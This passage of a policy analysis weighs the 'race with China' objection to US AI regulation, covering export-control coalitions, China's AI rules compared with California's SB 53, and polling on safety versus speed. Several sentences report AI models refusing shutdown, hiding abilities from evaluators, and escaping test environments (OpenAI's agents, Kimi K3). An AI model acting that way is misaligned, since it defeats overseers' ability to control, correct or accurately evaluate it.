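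Silicon Ranch replies, more practically, that one organization can work on controls while another talks to Chinese researchers. Some of those talks, on subjects such as safety frameworks, have succeeded while the controls were in force. The article also proposes a compromise in which the United States would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power in the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The Trump administration has since moved the other way, setting out in November 2026 to block remote access to the latest chips.

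The worry that America will use its lead to go faster is harder to answer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes racing without safeguards as accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. Mast calls the contest with China an "indefinite race", and if the race never ends, no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down for safety. The controls could still be worth having if the alternative were an equally reckless race with a closer rival, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they give America more time to make AI safe.

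### Where the allies part

The six senators who introduced AI OVERWATCH all voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. They were the Republicans Banks, Cotton and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and the Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada. Removing the moratorium was the Democratic Party's position. The vote is weak evidence of what the three Republicans thought of the moratorium, because the result was already certain and none of them was among the eight Republicans counted earlier as opponents or doubters.

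In May 2025, Mast voted in the House for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, and Krishnamoorthi voted against it. Each voted with his party on a bill mostly about taxes and spending. A lawmaker's support for chip controls is therefore very weak evidence of whether he or she wants AI rules at home.

The organizations have divided more openly. Microsoft endorsed AI OVERWATCH, but it also appears on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. The framework calls for lighter federal regulation. Microsoft's endorsement of AI OVERWATCH makes commercial sense, since Khawam names its cloud business among those that could qualify for easier exports to friendly countries under the bill.

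Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposite side on domestic rules. The group says it campaigned against the preemption in the Great American AI Act with Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen and progressive organizations such as Demand Progress, and that together they gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. Woolf reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both opposed the 2025 moratorium. Safety groups have found different partners for each fight, and support for chip controls has not carried over to state laws.

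The allies also disagree about slowing American development. AI OVERWATCH would require the administration to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", and Mast wants the country to get further ahead. Safety advocates who favour a pause mostly want China to pause too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

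Talks with Beijing would probably strain the alliance most. Banks hopes the United States will "never send" its AI chips to China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants a verified deal between the two countries. Under his plan, summarized in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, and no single project could build an overwhelming lead. Frontier data centres would publish their research. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy computing power that the other had added since making it. A hawk who supports chip controls to keep China behind would have to oppose nearly all of this.

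### Attempts to discredit the alliance

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended chip sales to China, has attacked AI safety advocates over their funding. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for a global campaign to frighten people about AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that opinion differs between the two countries, but not that a charity caused the difference. Even if his claim about the funding were true, it wouldn't make the safety advocates' arguments wrong.

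Conservative commentators attacked AI OVERWATCH by pointing to its less conservative supporters. In January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer wrote that its supporters in the media were largely "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staff and "Democrat AI executives" such as Amodei. The charge had some basis, since Amodei did support chip controls. But Model Republic found that every House cosponsor at the time was a Republican, which makes it hard to present the bill as a Democratic project.

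Safety advocates accuse their critics of inconsistency in return. According to Strange Loop Canon's summary, Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while the same critics support chip sales that could erase most of the American advantage. If a 2% cost increase meant 2% less computing power, a tenfold lead would shrink to about 9.8-fold, whereas loose export rules might shrink it to 1.7-fold. The comparison leaves out delays and legal risk, which can cost a developer more than paperwork. Sacks could respond with his argument about Chinese dependence on American chips, but he would have to show that this dependence is worth more than the computing power China would gain.

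## China's own AI rules as an answer to the objection

American chip controls burden Chinese AI developers, and so do their own government's rules, which people who make the race objection usually leave out. Beijing has issued binding AI rules since 2022, so the claim that China does not regulate AI is false. Some of these rules require companies to send officials a safety assessment before launching a product, which none of the American state laws on frontier models does. But Chinese rules deal mostly with what AI tells the public, and very little with catastrophic risk. They are also only a partial answer to the objection, because they were already in force while American developers held their lead.

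### Which rules bind

As of November 2026, China had no national law covering AI as a whole, according to the business news site Caixin (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Ministries instead issue rules for particular uses of AI, under broader laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun trace these rules back to 2022 and think the system has largely taken shape (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026).

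| Measure | In force or issued | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | Binding | Registration of influential algorithms; users can switch off personalized results |
| "Deep synthesis" rules on AI-made text, sound and images | January 2023 | Binding | Registration, identity checks on users, labels |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding | Security assessment, lawful training data, content moderation, complaints |
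| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Visible labels on AI-made content, and hidden ones in the file |
| Cybersecurity Law's AI article | January 2026 | Binding law, but with no specific duty for developers | State support for AI research, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | Binding | Ethics committees, and expert review of some high-risk work |
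| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidelines | Ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour |
| Companion AI measures | July 2026 | Binding | Safety assessment, protection of minors, limits on emotional dependence |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | A list of risks and recommended responses |

Registration applies to algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, a description broad enough to fit almost any public chatbot. The provider files details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and assesses the service's security. In practice, officials require a generative AI service to be registered before it launches, so the system works much like licensing.

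Chinese regulators are preparing more rules. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), another Han Kun analysis, reports that they have consulted on rules for digital humans, which are AI characters with a human appearance. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) records another consultation, in September 2026, on minors' use of the internet.

### A chatbot in China and a frontier model in California

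Suppose a company wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public on 1 March 2027, and the chatbot can play the part of a virtual friend. That feature brings it under the companion rules, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out article by article. Before launch the company must:

1. obtain its training data lawfully, clean and label it, and make sure it complies with "socialist core values";
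2. set up content filters, a complaints channel and plans for emergencies;
3. identify minors and give them a separate mode with time limits and parental controls, get a guardian's consent for children under 14, and block virtual partners or relatives for everyone under 18;
4. tell users that they are talking to an AI and label what it produces;
5. register the algorithm, assess the service's safety and send the report to the provincial internet regulator.

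App stores must check that the company has done the assessment and filing before they list the app. After launch, the company would have to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seemed about to attempt suicide. If the chatbot reached 100,000 monthly users in June, the company would have to assess it again.

The companion rules don't cover work assistants or chatbots that only answer factual questions. Their providers would skip most of the third step but would still have to register, moderate content and label it under the older rules.

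The table sets these duties beside those of California's SB 53. The Chinese column combines the generative AI and companion rules.

| | Public chatbot with a companion feature in China | Large frontier developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of any size | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Before release | Register, and send officials a safety assessment | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report |
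| Main concern | Banned content, addiction, minors, personal data | Mass casualties, huge damage, loss of control |
| Models used only inside the company | Largely outside the rules | The framework must cover them, and the state receives risk summaries |
| When something goes wrong | Restrict or suspend a service that poses major risks | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Highest fine | About $30,000 under the companion rules | $1 million per violation |
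| Power to stop the service | Yes | No |

Under China's rules, a start-up with no revenue has to complete the steps above before its first Chinese user signs up, whereas SB 53 would require little or nothing of it. President Trump's complaint about the burden on start-ups therefore applies much more to China's rules than to SB 53.

California's maximum fine is more than 30 times the companion rules' maximum of about $30,000, which applies only where no other law sets a penalty and the violation has endangered someone's life or health. But Chinese officials can also order a company to stop offering the service, which a large company would fear far more than the fine.

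Companies seem to take the rules seriously. On the day the companion rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's biggest AI services, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua did not say the rules were the reason, though the timing suggests they were.

### How much of this is safety regulation

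Many of the duties serve censorship. The companion rules' list of banned content begins with anything that endangers "national security, honor, and interests", incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. Developers have to pay for the filters and checks that keep such content out, but this spending doesn't make anyone safer from a dangerous model. The First Amendment would stop an American legislature from imposing most of these duties.

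The rules on minors and emotional dependence are closer to what American states do. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai compared a draft of the companion rules with laws in New York and California. 辛 concluded that the American laws let users decide how close to get to an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China tries to build social values into the product. California has since moved some way towards the Chinese approach by requiring outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

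Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic risk but required little. The 2024 version of the governance framework already said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

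The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of tests to attack real systems. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human control.

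However, the framework's stated purpose is to build consensus on how to handle such risks. A developer that ignores it breaks no law unless a binding rule imposes the same duty. The framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority, and it says that China should "research" common principles for catastrophic risk, so those principles do not yet exist. The Carnegie Endowment described the 2025 version as an account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. California's SB 53 also lets developers set their own safety standards, but the state can enforce the frameworks they publish.

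Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged other gaps, saying that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails (央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report). Under the companion rules, provincial regulators review the assessments on paper once a year and can inspect a company that has skipped one. How closely they look probably varies by province.

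Most of these rules also apply only when a company offers a service to the public in China. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion measures would probably not cover services for internal use or research. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the duties in the worked example would not cover the test. Such an escape is plausible, because in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

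### The November statements and the delayed AI law

A general AI law could fill some of these gaps, but China has been slow to write one. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the legislative process (IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a technology news report).

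The agency repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Developers would have to do more to manage risks and to disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from the news site ifeng. Requiring developers to disclose incidents would bring Chinese law closer to SB 53, but Wang gave no date for the law in the published reports.

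Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to make compliance easier, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision and looser rules. Chinese officials evidently share the American worry that rules slow developers down, but they have responded by softening the rules instead of giving them up. At the same event, Wang called AI safety a global challenge that no company, industry or country could solve alone (新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026)).

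Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

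The essay is evidence that people outside America also worry about losing control of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that China will restrain its developers. Jacquesthibs notes that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The author also wants each country to choose rules that suit its own circumstances, and blames unilateral export controls for splitting the global AI industry.

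### Who has used the answer in American debates

Scholars have made this argument since at least 2023. That June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that regulating AI would not set America back in its race with China, partly because Chinese developers faced strict rules and censorship at home. In October 2025, while explaining SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins mentioned China's frameworks only to say that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" were watching California.

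Blackburn, Cantwell, Newsom, Wiener, Hochul and the Illinois sponsors decided the successful cases, and none of them cited China's AI rules in their reported remarks on the measures. On this evidence, no American measure owed its passage to the argument that China regulates AI too.

Politics may discourage lawmakers from citing China's rules in support of AI regulation. A Republican who distrusts Beijing is unlikely to support a bill because China has similar rules, and a Democrat who makes the comparison risks being asked about censorship. Opponents have already cited China's rules as an argument against regulation, as the James Madison Institute did when it opposed federal vetting of models.

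### What the answer proves

The argument answers the claim that Chinese developers face no rules. It is weaker against the second premise, that they would bear no burden equal to that of the new American rule. The American lead already reflects China's existing rules, so those rules would not make up for time lost to a new American law. Only a further Chinese rule, possibly the planned AI law, would offset the delay.

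China's companion rules cover services for the public in China, so they add nothing to the cost of serving a customer in Brazil or California. A Chinese developer competing abroad can therefore avoid many of the duties it has at home.

China's experience is more useful against the first premise, that rules slow developers enough to matter. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to assess and register public chatbots before release, yet their models have come close to the American ones. The Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes the gap as steadily narrowing and reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in July 2026 in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis.

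Still, Chinese models might have been even better without the checks. Chinese developers could also learn from methods that American companies had already worked out, while an American developer at the frontier has nobody to copy.

### Rules or chips

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese models trail American ones mainly because of limited access to chips rather than because of rules, so the gap does not seem to be a warning against regulation. Chinese developers name computing power as their main constraint, and TC260's framework lists foreign export controls among the risks to the supply of chips and software.

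The timing of the rules supports the same conclusion, because registration and assessment come shortly before public release, after the model is trained. They can delay a product without delaying the research behind the next one, whereas a chip shortage limits training itself. At the 2024 growth rate, a tenfold shortage of computing power amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Registration would have to delay every model by that long to matter as much, and Chinese companies release new models far more often than that.

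The evidence is not conclusive. Developers have reasons to blame Washington's export controls rather than their own government, and content rules may affect research indirectly by limiting training data or scaring off investors. Zhou also reports a widespread industry view that electricity is replacing chips as the main limit on AI computing, though this view is about the world as a whole. No study appears to have separated the effect of China's rules from that of its chip shortage.

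### Why the answer does not cover a halt

China's rules do little to help Americans who want to stop or slow frontier development, because none of them requires Chinese developers to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that pacing frontier development worldwide would require cooperation with China. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, replied that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing released Framework 3.0 that same month. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chinese leaders are more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI acting on its own.

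House Speaker Mike Johnson therefore had a stronger case for rejecting a one-sided halt than OpenAI had for objecting to California's reporting duties. An agreement between the two governments would change that. Their leaders agreed in September to hold talks on AI. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails". China's official record of the meeting gives few details, so it is not yet clear whether the guardrails would bind developers in either country.

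## What polls and experiments show about the race argument

The lawmakers behind the successful measures seldom answered the race argument, and polls suggest that this hurt them little with voters. Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, most prefer safety rules to faster development. Few people base their vote on the issue, though. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether warnings about China turn Americans against a domestic AI law.

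### Polls on blocking state laws

On 18 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate removed the moratorium, the Institute for Family Studies and the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported it. Respondents opposed it by about three to one (Toscano and Bailey, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*). The institute is a conservative think tank and was critical of the moratorium.

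Common Sense Media, which campaigned against the moratorium, paid for another poll, of 1,022 voters. It found that 59% opposed a federal ban on state AI regulation, according to Evotek's *Voters Reject Federal Ban on State AI Regulation*. Opposition was 70% overall and 68% among Republicans when the question said that a ban could "roll back protections for kids and teens" (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*). That wording gave people a reason to oppose the ban, which probably explains much of the 11-point difference. A warning that state laws could help China might have lowered opposition.

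In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked voters about using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% were opposed and 19% were in favour, leaving 24% who took neither side. The word "block" makes preemption sound bad, and its supporters would have preferred a question about a single national standard. Some people may also have disliked using a military bill to do this.

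### Safety rules or faster development

The best-known poll on the trade-off between AI safety rules and speed comes from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious interest in finding support for slowing down. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in 2025, 80% of a nationally representative sample of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. The rules had the support of 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

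In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must have given both answers, since the two groups add up to 159% of the sample. They share the goal behind the race objection but reject its conclusion.

The question has weaknesses as a test of the objection. It did not name China. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which makes caution sound like the status quo, although no broad federal AI law existed. The question also combined AI safety with data security, which people may value because they fear hackers. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 80% result does not show support for a law like SB 53.

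In a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might cede the American lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, but by a smaller margin than Democrats.

In March 2025 the firm asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in both parties chose the rules, whereas Swartz claims only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents in 2026. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, but Trump and his officials also campaigned against state AI laws in the intervening year, which could also have reduced it.

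The alternative that a poll offers respondents matters at least as much. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, each with a counterargument (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) includes ceding "strategic ground to China" in its summary of the case against regulation. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

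| Survey | Choice offered | More cautious option | Less cautious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Maintain safety rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
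| America's New Majority Project, after the China warning | Limits on AI development, or developing AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

A ban polls far behind mandatory standards but far ahead of no regulation, so a campaigner could show support for a ban by comparing it only with no regulation. The 78% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because few politicians propose no regulation at all. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, for example, would pair preemption with federal safety duties, and none of these questions covers that trade.

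The warning about China changed some minds. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but half the respondents still wanted limits.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, came closer to measuring whether people found the case against regulation persuasive. It surveyed 1,202 adults from online opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal would have required AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and healthcare, to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including that "being so cautious will hurt innovation". Yet majorities of both parties supported the proposed rules, according to Government Technology.

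Campaigners and political consultants paid for or ran many of the other polls. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want protection from AI, commissioned one in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online that March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. It also found that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, so the results could be reported as showing either an alarmed public or an evenly divided one. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the firm of asking leading questions to find messages that would help Democrats. ITIF, the think tank whose analyst defended the moratorium, also takes a side in the dispute, but it concedes that the underlying anxieties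 are real.

### What experiments have tested

The 14-point shift may overstate the effect of the China argument. The pollsters asked the same people before and after presenting the argument, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed that it was supposed to matter. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by showing the argument to only some people and comparing the two groups' answers.

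The closest such test is from 2018, years before the fight over state AI laws. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research group on AI governance, describes how it told everyone that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. A comparison group read nothing else. The others read one of three short news articles:

- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China;
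- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking, after a similar warning, calling for AI to serve all of humanity.

Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of more spending on military AI and one in favour of cooperation with China, even if it meant losing some American advantages. The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military spending by 27%. Many people did not see the two policies as alternatives, and the correlation between the two answers was −0.05.

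This is weak evidence about the race objection. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the official's article may have given its readers little new information. The researchers asked about military spending and cooperation, and someone whose views on those topics didn't change might still worry that a state law would slow OpenAI.

*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment in which warnings about China made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy by similar amounts. The study was not about AI, but if the effect carried over, the race argument could win over some Democrats too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people rated different combinations of regulatory features. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale,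 and political ideology did not predict support for regulation. The researchers did not test how arguments against regulation affected that support.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe one real law, such as SB 53, to four randomly chosen groups, then give one group the China argument, one a safety argument, one both arguments and one neither. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, slightly fewer than Blue Rose surveyed.

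For now, the best clues about which version of the argument works come from message testing, which is less rigorous. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting control of chips and using them against the United States (Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). That fear strengthens the case for export controls, the only AI restrictions in these cases whose sponsors relied mainly on rivalry with China. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the speakers differ in many ways besides their arguments, so the comparison cannot show which argument persuaded people.

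Many Americans also think the United States has already lost the lead. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of adults conducted on 22–28 June, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% said the two were equal, and a third were unsure. Among Republicans, 30% put China ahead and 17% put the United States ahead. This belief could make people more eager to remove rules, or less moved by warnings about losing a lead they don't think the country has.

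### How much voters cared in November 2026

People can prefer safety rules and still vote based on other issues. Estimates of the share of voters who cared about AI in the midterm elections range from 1% to 56%, depending on the question.

The highest figure comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% called the subject a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Hendrix says the subject was AI and data centres, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says it was AI data centres. If Reason is right, the poll did not ask about AI in general. The question also let people name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

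The figures were much lower when people had to pick one issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, Reason reports. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

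The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly.

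These results provide little evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk. Reason identifies electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres, and Mills also lists water use and damage to the environment.

Persily thought broader anxieties about AI had affected how people saw data centres, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. People in Cygnal's focus groups worried about surveillance and called the centres "soulless". But those complaints are more about jobs, privacy and the power of large companies than about AI escaping human control.

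Data centres also did not clearly decide who won. Most voters who opposed one in their community backed Democrats, according to CBS News, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted for their own party. Climate Power, a campaign group, promoted a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Democrats found it harder to stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centres.

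### From opinion to law

By 6 December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law, although pollsters had found majority support for stricter rules since at least March 2025. Senators blocked two binding bills in September 2026, weeks before an election. Trump signed his order against state AI laws the month after YouGov found that voters opposed preemption of such laws by three to one.

Rough arithmetic shows why politicians can ignore such large majorities. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI and they split 80 to 9, as Gallup's respondents did. The candidate who supports safety rules gains a net 0.7 percentage points. If 3% vote on AI, the gain is about two points. That could decide a close race, but a candidate might lose as much if a well-funded super PAC opposed them. The gain could be smaller still, because many of those voters may care only about data centres.

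In a local ballot on data centres, by contrast, voters decide one question, and the result takes effect without committee approval, 60 Senate votes or a president's signature. No state has held such a vote on a frontier AI law.

Public opinion probably helped defeat the moratorium by making it safer for Republican senators to break with the White House. But the senators also had specific reasons to do so, such as child safety and performers' rights, which organized groups pressed on them. The polls alone had not stopped Cruz and Blackburn from agreeing on a five-year freeze eleven days after YouGov's survey. State legislators likewise had little to fear from voters when they passed frontier AI laws, which may explain why so few of them rebutted the argument about China.

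The new Congress will include members who campaigned on AI rules. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) names two of them. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models. Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won a Republican-held House seat. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to keep control of the subject.
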